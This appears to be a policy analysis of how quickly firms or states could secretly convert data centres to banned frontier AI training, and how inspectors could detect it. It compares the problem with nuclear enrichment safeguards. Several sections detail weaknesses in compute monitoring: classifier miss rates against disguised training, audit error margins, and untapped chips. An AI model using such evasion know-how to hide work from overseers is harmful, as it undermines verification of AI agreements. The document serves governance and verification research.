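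The best evidence on a 2026 run concerns GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that this was OpenAI's largest training run and used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman wouldn't discuss the model's architecture but said OpenAI had never trained on so many GPUs before. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports that they were Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips.

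Epoch AI counts one GB200, a common Grace Blackwell chip, as 2.53 H100s, so 100,000 of them equal about 253,000 H100s. OpenAI hasn't said how long the run took. Three months would give 8 × 10^26 FLOP at the working rate and 2 × 10^27 FLOP at the MIRI draft's rate. Across both rates, a run of two to four months would give between 5 × 10^26 and 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP.

Extrapolating the long-term trend gives a figure slightly above that range. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Starting from Grok 4, that rate would give about 3 × 10^27 by the time OpenAI released Astra. But individual models don't follow the trend closely. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI attributes partly to OpenAI's decision to put more effort into post-training. A reasonable working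 figure for a 2026 frontier run is 10^27, though it could be off by a factor of two or three.

Some of this uncertainty cancels out. If Astra's GPUs ran faster than the working rate, the run used more FLOP than estimated, but a converted fleet of similar chips would probably run faster too. Whatever the true rate, a party with a million H100-equivalents and OpenAI's methods would need about a quarter of the time OpenAI needed with 253,000, before any losses from pooling.

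Frontier training runs will keep getting larger until a halt begins. PC Gamer reports plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for Astra's successor. Training on all of them for as long as Astra was trained would take roughly 4 × 10^27 FLOP.

### Four cases

We use OpenAI as an example of a leading American firm. It had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI reports that it committed to roughly triple its compute spending in 2026, so it may have about 5 million now. This is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, a share that would be 3 to 6 million H100-equivalents today. We assume the firm converts half of its fleet and keeps serving customers with the rest. The conversion would require its government's consent or tolerance.

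No public source gives a chip count for a single large Chinese developer. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes many Chinese developers as having about a tenth of the compute of their frontier competitors. A tenth of OpenAI's estimated fleet is 500,000 H100-equivalents, or about a seventh of all AI compute in China. China's largest technology companies may have more.

The state cases use mid-range estimates of the national stocks, 26 million H100-equivalents for the United States and 3.5 million for China. The state takes half of its stock in an open conversion and 1% or 5%, spread over many sites, in a covert diversion.

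| Case | H100-equivalents converted | e | Conversion delay | Run of 10^27 FLOP | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US firm, half its fleet | 2.5 million | 0.8 | 1 week | 14 days | 3 weeks |
| Large Chinese firm, half its fleet | 250,000 | 0.7 | 1 week | 165 days | 6 months |
| United States, half its stock openly | 13 million | 0.4 | 1 month | 6 days | 5 weeks |
| China, half its stock openly | 1.75 million | 0.4 | 1 month | 41 days | 10 weeks |
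| United States, 5% covertly | 1.3 million | 0.4 | 1 month | 56 days | 12 weeks |
| United States, 1% covertly | 260,000 | 0.4 | 1 month | 278 days | 10 months |
| China, 5% covertly | 175,000 | 0.4 | 1 month | 413 days | 15 months |
| China, 1% covertly | 35,000 | 0.4 | 1 month | 5.7 years | 5.7 years |

The American firm finishes before the American government does, despite having a fifth as many chips, because its conversion delay is about three weeks shorter. If a developer cooperated, the government would be about as fast.

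Taking half of a country's chips for one run is also wasteful. Ten campuses the size of Huawei's in Inner Mongolia would have less than half as many chips as the open Chinese case, but they would lose less to pooling, so the run would take only 10 days longer (51 instead of 41). A government would therefore do better to start with its largest sites and leave out the small ones.

The two shortest runs would probably take longer than estimated. The American firm's run would use ten times as much computing power as Astra's, and nobody has shown that a single run can use that much efficiently. If the firm could efficiently use only as many chips as OpenAI used for Astra, its breakout time would be five months.

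Colossus 2, the largest single site, falls between these cases. It would need about three weeks to perform 10^27 FLOP, plus the conversion delay. But Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI as sharing the site, so one company couldn't convert all of it without displacing the others.

Training steps also have to run in sequence, because each starts from the weights the previous step produced. DeepSeek-V3 took about 240,000 steps. To fit that many into the six days of the open American case, the sites would have to complete a step every two seconds, which would be very hard for a hundred sites on ordinary network links. Slower steps would hardly affect the breakout time, though, because the conversion delay is much longer than the run.

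A state with that much capacity might prefer to train a much larger model. In 100 days, 13 million H100-equivalents with the same losses could perform 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP, or 18 times the working size. Epoch AI estimated that a US national project could do a 100-day run of about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP after three years of spending $244 billion a year, the same share of the economy as the Apollo program at its peak. Converting half of the existing American stock would provide about 15% of that without new construction.

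Every fleet could easily exceed the legal limit of 10^24 FLOP. Even 1% of China's stock of chips would pass it in about two days. The larger fleets would still take hours, because small models can't make good use of so many chips.

### Which inputs matter most

The table starts from the leading US firm, whose breakout time is 21 days, and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Fast end | Breakout time | Slow end | Breakout time |
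|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips converted | 5 million | 14 days | 250,000 | 152 days |
| Conversion delay | 1.5 days | 16 days | 8 weeks | 70 days |
| FLOP required | 5 × 10^26 | 14 days | 3 × 10^27 | 50 days |
| Useful rate per chip | 10^15 per second | 13 days | 1.5 × 10^14 per second | 46 days |
| e | 0.95 | 19 days | 0.45 | 33 days |

The number of chips affects this firm's breakout time most, followed by the conversion delay. Losses from links, power and pooling matter least, although they take up much of the engineering debate about whether serving sites can be used for training.

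The delay matters much less to a party with few chips. If China secretly diverted 5% of its chips and needed eight weeks to start the run instead of a month, its breakout time would rise from 15 months to 16. If the run needed 3 × 10^27 FLOP instead of 10^27, China would need three and a half years.

### Algorithmic progress

Better algorithms and data reduce C. At the threefold annual rate cited in the MIRI draft, C would fall to a ninth of its value in two years. If the large Chinese firm waited that long and then converted the same number of chips, its run would take 18 days instead of 165. The American firm's run would take less than two days, so nearly all of its breakout time would be the week it spent converting.

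The number of chips would probably grow too. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If the world's running capacity also kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the same share of it would finish the same run about eight times faster each year.

Progress in training methods also makes very slow runs pointless. If the FLOP required falls threefold a year and the number of chips stays the same, a party facing a run of more than about 11 months would finish sooner by waiting for better methods before starting. Each day of waiting shortens an 11-month run by about a day, and a longer run by more than that. A party with 1% of China's chips could wait about 20 months, train for 11, and finish in a little over two and a half years instead of 5.7.

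Epoch AI uses a similar argument, which also accounts for better hardware and bigger budgets, to estimate that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile.

Threefold progress is a doubtful assumption under a strict halt, because the MIRI draft would ban much of the research needed for it. A party would have to make the improvements secretly or get them from countries outside the agreement. *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that some improvements, such as the Transformer (the design behind today's language models), work better at large scale. Parties with small clusters might therefore have trouble discovering such methods and would gain less from them.

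### Starting from an existing model

Starting from a good base model would halve the run if pre-training and RL took equal amounts of chip time. The large Chinese firm's breakout time would then fall from six months to three, and the American firm's from three weeks to two.

A developer can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method loosely called distillation. *Keeping up with the GPTs* estimates that this can save several times the compute, though the evidence is patchy. DeepSeek improved small Qwen models with outputs from its R1 model, and on a mathematics test they matched models with orders of magnitude more pre-training. On GPQA Diamond, the saving was only several-fold. Olmo 3 outperformed the best other open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training.

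Distillation helps a party that is behind the frontier. A fourfold saving would cut the Chinese firm's run to about six weeks. But the resulting model would at best roughly match the one it was distilled from, and would probably be worse at tasks its developers hadn't targeted. A party trying to surpass the best existing model would still need large-scale training of its own. According to the article, distillation is also unlikely to make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

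Distillation doesn't need much data. Developers have distilled R1 with around 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax, a Chinese developer, may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

### Experiments and failed runs

These times assume one successful run by a party that already knows what to do. Developers normally use far more compute working that out than on the final run. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. The shares were 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, data generation, unreleased models and other research.

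At those ratios, developing a model takes between 4.4 and 10.4 times as much computing as the final run alone. The American firm would need nine weeks to five months rather than two weeks, and the Chinese firm would need two to nearly five years rather than 165 days. Denain and Wu caution that they measured spending, not FLOP, and that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs. Spending is arguably the better measure for breakout time, because a chip assigned to an experiment is unavailable for the final run even when it sits idle.

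The multiples are probably too high for a single prohibited model, since the budgets also cover research for later models and other products. The lower multiple is also unreliable because MiniMax's share depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one video model. Without that model, the share falls to about 12%.

Large experimental budgets can be worthwhile. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who considers experiments essential before a company commits to a long and costly pre-training run. Grok 4 may show what happens without enough of them. Its developer pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model, yet it wasn't markedly better than smaller competitors, and some people suspect that it lacked their algorithmic improvements. GPT-5, by contrast, took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks its whole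 development probably took more.

#### What a known recipe saves

A developer that trained a frontier model just before a halt has already run the experiments and has the code, the data and the records of what failed, so it could repeat the run with little extra work. A larger or better model would need some new experiments. If those took as much chip time as the final run, which is only a guess, the American firm's breakout time would be five weeks instead of three.

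Other parties could avoid some of this work by copying. Denain and Wu list several ways to do so, including reading publications, hearing rumors and studying a finished model's behavior. Just knowing that something works can save a lot of searching. A small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Other companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. Epoch AI estimates that one of them, DeepSeek's R1, took about a tenth as much training compute as o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative.

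If copying removed most of the need for experiments, companies behind the frontier would spend a much larger share of their computing on final runs. MiniMax's higher share fits that prediction, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to settle the question, but the evidence suggests that a follower relying on public information still has to do a lot of testing. A leak of a leading developer's code, data and training settings would probably save much more of that work, because the follower could repeat a recipe already tested at full scale.

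Some proposals for slowing AI would deliberately make those recipes public. *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues) recommends that governments require complete openness about AI research, so that each could see what the others were doing and dozens of companies could catch up with the frontier. But a country that left the deal would already have everyone's tested methods. It could go almost directly to the final run, so the times in the table of cases would be close to the whole breakout time.

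## Telling a converted facility from one that still serves customers

A breakout time of three weeks gives other governments three weeks to act only if they notice on the first day. The leading American firm in the cases above would spend the first week preparing and the next two training, so a sign that took a month to appear would come after the model was finished. A party secretly using 1% of a country's chips would need at least ten months. That leaves time for slower detection methods, but such a small diversion is much harder to see.

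### Signs visible from outside

If an operator stopped serving customers from a large site without moving them elsewhere, the customers would know within minutes. A firm that converted half its fleet would probably have to slow its service, raise prices or limit use, and users would complain within a day or two. A diversion of 1% would be too small to distinguish from normal variation. DeepSeek's service, for example, left free an average of 18% of the machines it used at its peak over a day.

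A loss of service can also have innocent causes. In May 2026, xAI retired several Grok models at short notice when it was about to lease Colossus 1 to Anthropic. An observer might have suspected a conversion to training instead.

Lost revenue takes longer to show. Listed American companies publish quarterly accounts, usually some weeks after the quarter ends, so a fall in sales could take up to four months to appear. Private and state-owned companies may publish nothing.

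A utility's ordinary meter readings could show a change within about a week, because a site that had switched to training would draw about as much power at night as by day. But some sites that still serve customers are nearly as busy at night as by day.

A facility's power draw varies more from second to second during training than when serving customers, and fast recorders on the grid might detect these swings within minutes. The recordings don't always show what caused a swing, as with the oscillation that ERCOT recorded in Texas. Utilities and grid operators keep most of this data private, and a government carrying out a conversion could order them not to disclose it.

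Employees might reveal a conversion before any instrument detected it, because they would hear of it during the preparations. A large run involves engineers, technicians and often a landlord's or utility's staff, any of whom might talk, though they might also stay silent. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) point out in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that interviews and whistleblower programs require inspectors to trust the operator's own people.

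### Measurements on the chips and the power supply

Nvidia's GPUs can report readings such as power draw, temperature and memory use every second. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier on nine of these readings from 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, and did almost as well with only five seconds of data. It caught 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work.

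Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier in response. The classifier identified only 43% to 87% of the hardest disguises when it had not seen them before, but it detected training spread over several GPUs at least 99.6% of the time. No test used more than eight GPUs, so it is uncertain how well the result carries over to a frontier run.

If a site with 100,000 chips were only serving customers, a classifier with a 3% false-positive rate would still flag about 3,000 chips at any moment. Inspectors therefore couldn't treat every flagged chip as a violation, and a diversion of 1% of the site could go unnoticed among the errors. A run that used the whole site would be much easier to detect. Even if the classifier recognized training on only 43% of the chips, it would flag 43,000. This assumes that the misses are spread evenly, but a good disguise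 might fool the classifier on every chip at once.

These readings are useful only if the operator can't falsify them. A cloud company can already rely on them to monitor a tenant, because it controls the machines. Inspectors monitoring the machines' owner would need tamper-resistant hardware to read and sign the data. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores an alternative for when inspectors trust neither the chip nor the computer it sits in. Inspectors would give the chip test calculations and infer how busy it was from its speed and memory use.

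Inspectors could also clamp their own current probe around a GPU's power cables. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested one on an Nvidia H200 hosted by Amodo Design, which builds verification hardware. In tests on AI models it hadn't seen before, their classifier used five seconds of data to separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. An improved classifier caught at least 98% of each, although one required an extra detection rule.

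*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that records a GPU's supply current during permitted work and flags anything that doesn't resemble it. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for many alarms at once instead of responding to each one.

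Kimpson's method also depends on the original recording. If the recording leaves out some permitted work, the monitor raises constant alarms, so inspectors at least know that something is wrong. If the operator has corrupted the recording, the monitor can miss training without showing any sign of a fault. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely and test the monitor with known training, though Kimpson found that this test doesn't expose every kind of corruption.

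Inspectors could detect a large conversion by probing a small random sample of chips. If half the chips at a site were being used for training, a random sample of ten would have a 99.9% chance of including at least one of them.

#### A meter for the whole building

A power meter on the cable into the building is simpler because it doesn't require access to the chips. Kimpson and colleagues wrote software that recognizes training by the rhythm of its power swings, even when that rhythm drifts. In simulations, five minutes of readings at two per second were enough for it to recognize at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

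A 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute period would still mean about three false alarms a day at every site serving customers, so inspectors would have to combine readings over a longer time. Only one of the study's eight disguises defeated the software, hiding training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods. Combining readings over a full day caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At that rate, daily checks of the 99 large sites that Epoch AI tracks would produce a false alarm about every ten days.

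In small training experiments, that disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same model quality by 93% to 267%. If the increase were the same at frontier scale, a secret run on 5% of American chips would take 15 to 29 weeks instead of eight.

All these results come from simulated power data, in which the training run used about 90% of the AI workload's peak power. They don't show how well the meter would detect training in a small part of a site. The simulated runs also completed about one step per second, while DeepSeek-V3's steps took 20 seconds, so the method needs testing on real frontier runs. Other work with a similar rhythm can cause false alarms.

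### Auditing a company's compute accounts

Regulators could also require companies to account for how they use compute. Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, a company would log the chip-hours of every job, along with details such as the type of chip, who started the job and what data it used. AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs into categories, and an outside auditor would check the result.

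Each report would describe perhaps 30 projects that the company said were not capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. A project using 6% of the compute of all such projects would have an 84% chance of appearing in a given report, but the auditor would still have to recognize a false description.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explains that the auditor has to verify that the company uses the compute the auditor can see as it claims, and that it has no other compute. Verifying the second would probably take purchase records, rental contracts and site visits.

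Dean and Larsen don't think a basic audit would withstand serious attempts at deception, but they argue that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. That would be tolerable for their purpose of confirming large cuts in capabilities research.

An error of 6% is too large for a ban on frontier training. OpenAI may now have about 5 million H100-equivalents, and 6% of that is 300,000, more than the estimated 253,000 that trained GPT-6 Astra. A hidden fleet of that size could complete 10^27 FLOP in about four months.

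Such a run would take more than a year only if the audit missed no more than 2% of OpenAI's fleet. For a run at the legal limit of 10^24 FLOP, the audit could miss only 0.002%, or about 100 chips. No realistic audit is that accurate, and nuclear material accounting has a similar problem at large plants.

Audits are also slow. With a report every two weeks and some time to check it, an auditor might take three to six weeks to find a violation.

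### Recording traffic and re-running a sample

The most thorough proposal is to record all data entering and leaving a group of AI machines, then rerun a random sample to check that the declared model produced the recorded outputs. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes how inspectors could do this without replacing existing AI hardware.

Inspectors would install network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable, on the front-end links. Each tap converts the traffic into hashes, short codes that would change if anyone altered the data but don't reveal its contents. The operator keeps the data, and the inspectors receive only the hashes.

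Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random. The operator has to produce the data behind them, and a separate set of computers runs the declared model on the same requests. The operator fails the check if it can't produce the data or the data doesn't match the hashes. If the model gives a different answer, the inspectors investigate, since a technical fault could also be responsible.

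A small sample is enough because the operator can't predict which records the inspectors will choose. If a share *f* of the records is false and inspectors check *n* of them, the chance of finding no false record is (1 − *f*)^*n*. When 1% of the records are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. When only 0.1% are false, inspectors need 3,000 checks for the same chance. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the total number of records, so a service that answers a billion requests a day needs no more checks than one that answers a million.

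Sampling can't reveal work that left no record, so the draft also calls for comparing the recorded work with what the machines could have done. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a tap design that is instead meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving through the tapped cables, which would make a secretly trained model hard to use.

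Taps would also make it hard for separate groups of machines to train together, especially when combined with bandwidth caps. A group of 300 H100-equivalents working alone would need about 260 years to complete 10^27 FLOP, though it could reach 10^24 FLOP in about three months.

#### Getting the same answer twice

Small rounding differences complicate re-execution because they can change a model's answer. *DiFR* (2025) cites an experiment in which a model run 1,000 times on the same prompt gave 80 different answers. Inspectors need to distinguish such differences from signs of another model or hidden data.

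DiFR fixes the randomness in a model's text generation, so the output can vary very little. After 300 tokens, it could distinguish almost perfectly between the declared model and a version compressed to 4 bits. Prime Intellect's TOPLOC instead checks a compact record of the model's intermediate results. Hagemann (2025) and co-authors report that it made no errors in their tests and could run up to 100 times faster than the original inference.

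*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) concludes that inspectors can reproduce answers exactly if they know certain details of the original computation, including the type of chip, the software versions and the number of requests the chip processed together. The demonstration used a model with only 4 billion parameters and software that wasn't optimized for speed.

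### What the operator would have to reveal

Re-execution requires data that an operator would be reluctant to share, including customers' conversations, the model's weights and the software that runs it. Under the system overview's plan, this data would stay inside the data center. The operator, the inspectors and a third party would each have computers there that they trusted, isolated from outside networks. A result would leave the data center only if all three agreed, and it would normally contain little more than whether the records had passed.

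Some information might still leak. At 1 kilobit per second, leaking the weights of a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would take about 250 years, but leaking a one-page description of a training method would take less than a minute. Leaks of algorithmic secrets and private conversations are therefore a more realistic concern than theft of the whole model.

Zero-knowledge proofs could reduce this risk by letting an operator prove to inspectors that an approved model produced an answer, without revealing the model or the conversation. The system overview treats them as a backup because producing a proof takes far more computing than running the model.

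In one test that the overview cites, an A100 took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At 50% utilization, the pass itself would take about a third of a second, so the proof took more than 2,000 times as long. Proving every answer this way would be impractical, but 100 A100s could produce 3,000 such proofs in less than seven hours. But frontier models are much larger, and reproducing an AI chip's rounding inside a proof is still an open problem.

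### How close the prototypes are

Plan A is the proposal in *AI 2040*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the technology for monitoring declared data centers would take one to two years to get ready. Its author had recently recommended grants to organizations developing that technology. Amodo Design is building prototypes for the plan.

Amodo's own assessment suggests that much of the work has barely begun. *Fides*, an open-source project that tests parts of the system in software, reports that of 17 engineering tasks, Amodo graded four as active, six as not started and seven as not on track. Memory wipes were listed separately as uncertain, making 18, so one task may appear twice. The tasks not started included new types of tap and software for reproducible inference. Security for the computers that rerun the work was not on track.

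Published results cover separate parts of the system. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* estimates that wiping a GB200 system and proving it was wiped would take about 24 hours, mainly because its disks are slow. In a Fides simulation, a device secretly ran one training step during each period of declared inference. Inspectors had about a 46% chance of catching it in one period and a more than 99.7% chance of catching it within ten.

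In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya leaves open whether the optical signal on the links between accelerators would be strong enough to copy, and whether factories could make enough taps in time. Cankaya recommends starting with a demonstration at a site that does only inference.

#### The case against concentrating on inference

Inference is a sensible place to start verification because its traffic is much lighter than training traffic, but there are good reasons not to focus on it alone. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that existing prototypes for verifying inference are loose enough for developers to work around some limits on training.

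Taps also can't monitor chips that inspectors haven't found. Astral Codex Ten cites an estimate that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The other 1.5% would be about 540,000 H100-equivalents, which could complete 10^27 FLOP in about four and a half months even if spread over a hundred sites, so tracing chips deserves effort too.

Reinforcement learning is another difficulty, because much of it is inference. An agreement that allowed some supervised training would also need a way to check that training. According to the system overview, this would require taps around a whole training cluster or on its much faster internal links.

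Power meters could be available sooner than taps and would detect large conversions, so testing them at a real data center would be a good use of money now. They would complement taps, which provide much better evidence of what the machines were doing.

### Detection time and the length of a run

The table compares detection times with the lengths of three training runs from the previous section. The first run uses 100,000 H100-equivalents and reaches the legal limit of 10^24 FLOP in seven hours. The other two reach 10^27 FLOP, one in 14 days on half of a leading American firm's fleet and the other in 278 days on 1% of American chips. Detection times are counted from the start of training and assume that inspectors already have the equipment in place. The times for the probes, telemetry and power meter are based on the experiments above, and the rest are rough estimates.

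| Sign or method | Time to detect | 7-hour run | 14-day run | 278-day secret run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost or slower service | Minutes to 2 days | In time if service stops | By day 2 | Probably never |
| Staff reports | Days to months, or never | Probably too late | Possibly in time | Possibly in time |
| Ordinary utility readings | About a week | Too late | About halfway | Only if most of a site converts |
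| Company accounts | 1 to 4 months | Too late | Too late | Probably never, since 1% is too small |
| Chip telemetry or current probes | Seconds to minutes | In time | Day 1 | Day 1, if the chips are monitored |
| Facility power meter | 5 minutes to a day | In time if undisguised | Day 1 or 2 | Day 1 or 2 if the run fills a site, otherwise doubtful |
| Compute audit | 3 to 6 weeks | Too late | Too late | Probably missed, since 1% is within the 6% error |
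| Taps with re-execution checks | 1 to 3 days | Too late | By day 3 | By day 3 if it leaves false records, never at untapped sites |

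## Civilian enrichment and reprocessing plants as a comparison

For more than sixty years, nuclear inspectors have had to worry that a state might finish a violation before they noticed it. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and a plant that recycles used reactor fuel separates plutonium that a weapons program could use.

### How much work a bomb's uranium takes

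Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235 (U-235), the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238 (U-238). Most power reactors need uranium with 3% to 5% U-235, while weapon-grade uranium has about 90%. Enrichment plants raise the share of U-235 by removing U-238, today almost always with gas centrifuges.

The separative work unit (SWU) measures the effort this takes. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, give the standard formula:

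SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are the fractions of U-235 in each. V is the function V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x)), which the physicist Paul Dirac derived. An enrichment plant's rating in SWU per year is like a data center's speed in FLOP per second.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, uses a threshold called the significant quantity. This is roughly the amount of material at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can't be ruled out. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of U-235 in uranium enriched to at least 20%. At 90% enrichment, that is 27.8 kilograms of uranium.

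The table applies the formula to one significant quantity. It assumes that the first step leaves 0.3% U-235 in the waste and that the second step's leftovers match natural uranium, so the plant can use them again.

| Step | SWU | Share of the work | Time at 1 million SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium to 4% | 3,980 | 74% | 1.5 days |
| 4% to 90% | 1,380 | 26% | half a day |
| Total | 5,360 | 100% | 2 days |

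Enriching natural uranium to 4% U-235 takes about three-quarters of the work needed to reach 90%. Natural uranium has about 140 other atoms for every atom of U-235. At 4% it has 24, so the plant has removed most of the atoms it needs to remove.

The exact share depends on the assumptions. Glaser (2008), in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment*, found that reaching 3.5% enrichment took 68% of the work in a plant that left slightly more U-235 in its waste. This fits Wood and colleagues' rule of thumb that starting with enriched uranium makes breakout about three times faster.

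The work required for the second step also depends on how much U-235 the operator is willing to waste. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, calculated that it takes between about 900 and 1,800 SWU from 4% feed. These figures are about 7% too low by the IAEA's definition, because Cochran counted 25 kilograms of enriched uranium instead of 25 kilograms of U-235.

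### What half a day leaves out

A commercial plant rated at a million SWU a year would nominally need half a day to turn 4% uranium into one significant quantity. No plant could do it that fast, because its operator would first have to change it over from making reactor fuel. Wood and colleagues expect that to take days if the machines stay as they are, and weeks or months more if the operator rebuilds part of the plant. The product is also a gas, and the IAEA estimates that turning highly enriched uranium compounds into finished metal parts takes another one to three weeks.

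The changeover therefore takes almost all of the breakout time at a large enrichment plant, just as the conversion delay takes almost all of the breakout time at a large AI site training up to the legal limit. At a small plant, the enrichment itself takes longest. Glaser estimated that a plant with 5,000 SWU a year could make just over 100 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium annually from 3.5% feed, or one significant quantity about every three months. A plant three times as large would make slightly less if it started from natural uranium. Glaser concluded that governments should keep stocks of enriched uranium gas as small as possible.

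The IAEA's conversion times also rest on the pessimistic assumption that the state has already built the other facilities, tested its methods and assembled every non-nuclear part of the bomb. The AI breakout times calculated earlier rest on a similar assumption, that the party already knows how to train the model.

### Plutonium and measurement error

Reprocessing plants dissolve used reactor fuel and separate the plutonium, so they produce weapon-usable material without being converted. The danger is that a state could remove some of this material without inspectors noticing.

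Inspectors check for missing material by adding what came in to the opening stock, then subtracting what went out and what remains. They call the difference material unaccounted for. It is never exactly zero, because much of the plutonium is in liquids, pipes and scrap that are hard to measure. Cochran put the usual difference at 0.5% to 1% of what a plant processes.

Japan's unfinished plant at Rokkasho shows how large such an error can be. Its maximum capacity is 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Used fuel is about 1% plutonium, so the plant would separate roughly 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. A 1% error would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

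The estimate of 8 tonnes is slightly high. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again* (2023) gives about 6.6 tonnes at full capacity. The table compares these figures with those for a pilot plant in Cochran's paper and with the output Rokkasho's operator plans for 2030.

| Plant | Plutonium a year | 1% error | Significant quantities |
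|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot plant, 80 tonnes of fuel | 0.8 tonnes | 8 kg | 1 |
| Rokkasho, plan for fiscal 2030 | 3.2 tonnes | 32 kg | 4 |
| Rokkasho at full capacity, panel's figure | 6.6 tonnes | 66 kg | 8 |
| Rokkasho at full capacity, round figure | 8 tonnes | 80 kg | 10 |

The loss would have to be even larger for inspectors to be confident that plutonium was missing. If 80 kilograms is one standard deviation and inspectors accept a false alarm in 5% of checks, the loss must reach about 260 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities, for them to have a 95% chance of detecting it.

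Rokkasho hasn't begun commercial operation. Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) reported in May that the completion date had moved 27 times. The government said the current deadline, the end of March 2027, was unchanged, but the local governor said the operator would definitely miss it. The operator finished presenting its case to the nuclear regulator in June, according to Saitama Shimbun's *再処理審査で原燃説明終了* (2026). In September, nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026) still said Japan's recycling policy lacked a clear path forward.

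The operator plans to separate the plant's first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium between October 2027 and March 2028, according to the summary in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026). That first batch alone would contain 75 significant quantities.

### Can inspections give timely warning?

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) says checks on AI should give "early and reliable" warning, a standard for inspections that it traces to a 1946 American report on controlling atomic energy. For AI, the paper takes "early" to mean before the violator gains a meaningful advantage.

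The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to make bomb components from each kind of material, and sets a goal for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion. The goals below are those Cochran quoted in 2005. The agency may accept longer detection times in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear work.

| Material | Time to make components | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
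| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Fresh compounds of either | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Either, in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Cochran thinks these goals fail. A state that already had the metal could shape it in less than a month, before diplomats had time to stop it. Cochran also doubts that inspectors could reliably detect slow diversion from a reprocessing plant unless an insider told them. At a large plant, measurement error could hide the loss of one significant quantity in about a month. Cochran would therefore ban enrichment plants, and reprocessing on any scale, in countries without nuclear weapons.

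The numbers in the table support the complaint about metal and compounds. The argument about slow diversion is less conclusive, because accounting isn't the only check. Inspectors also use cameras and seals, and a state diverting material can't know in advance which check will catch it. The IAEA calls this system of checks "safeguards" and says it deters violations through the risk of early detection, but accepts that nobody can really quantify deterrence.

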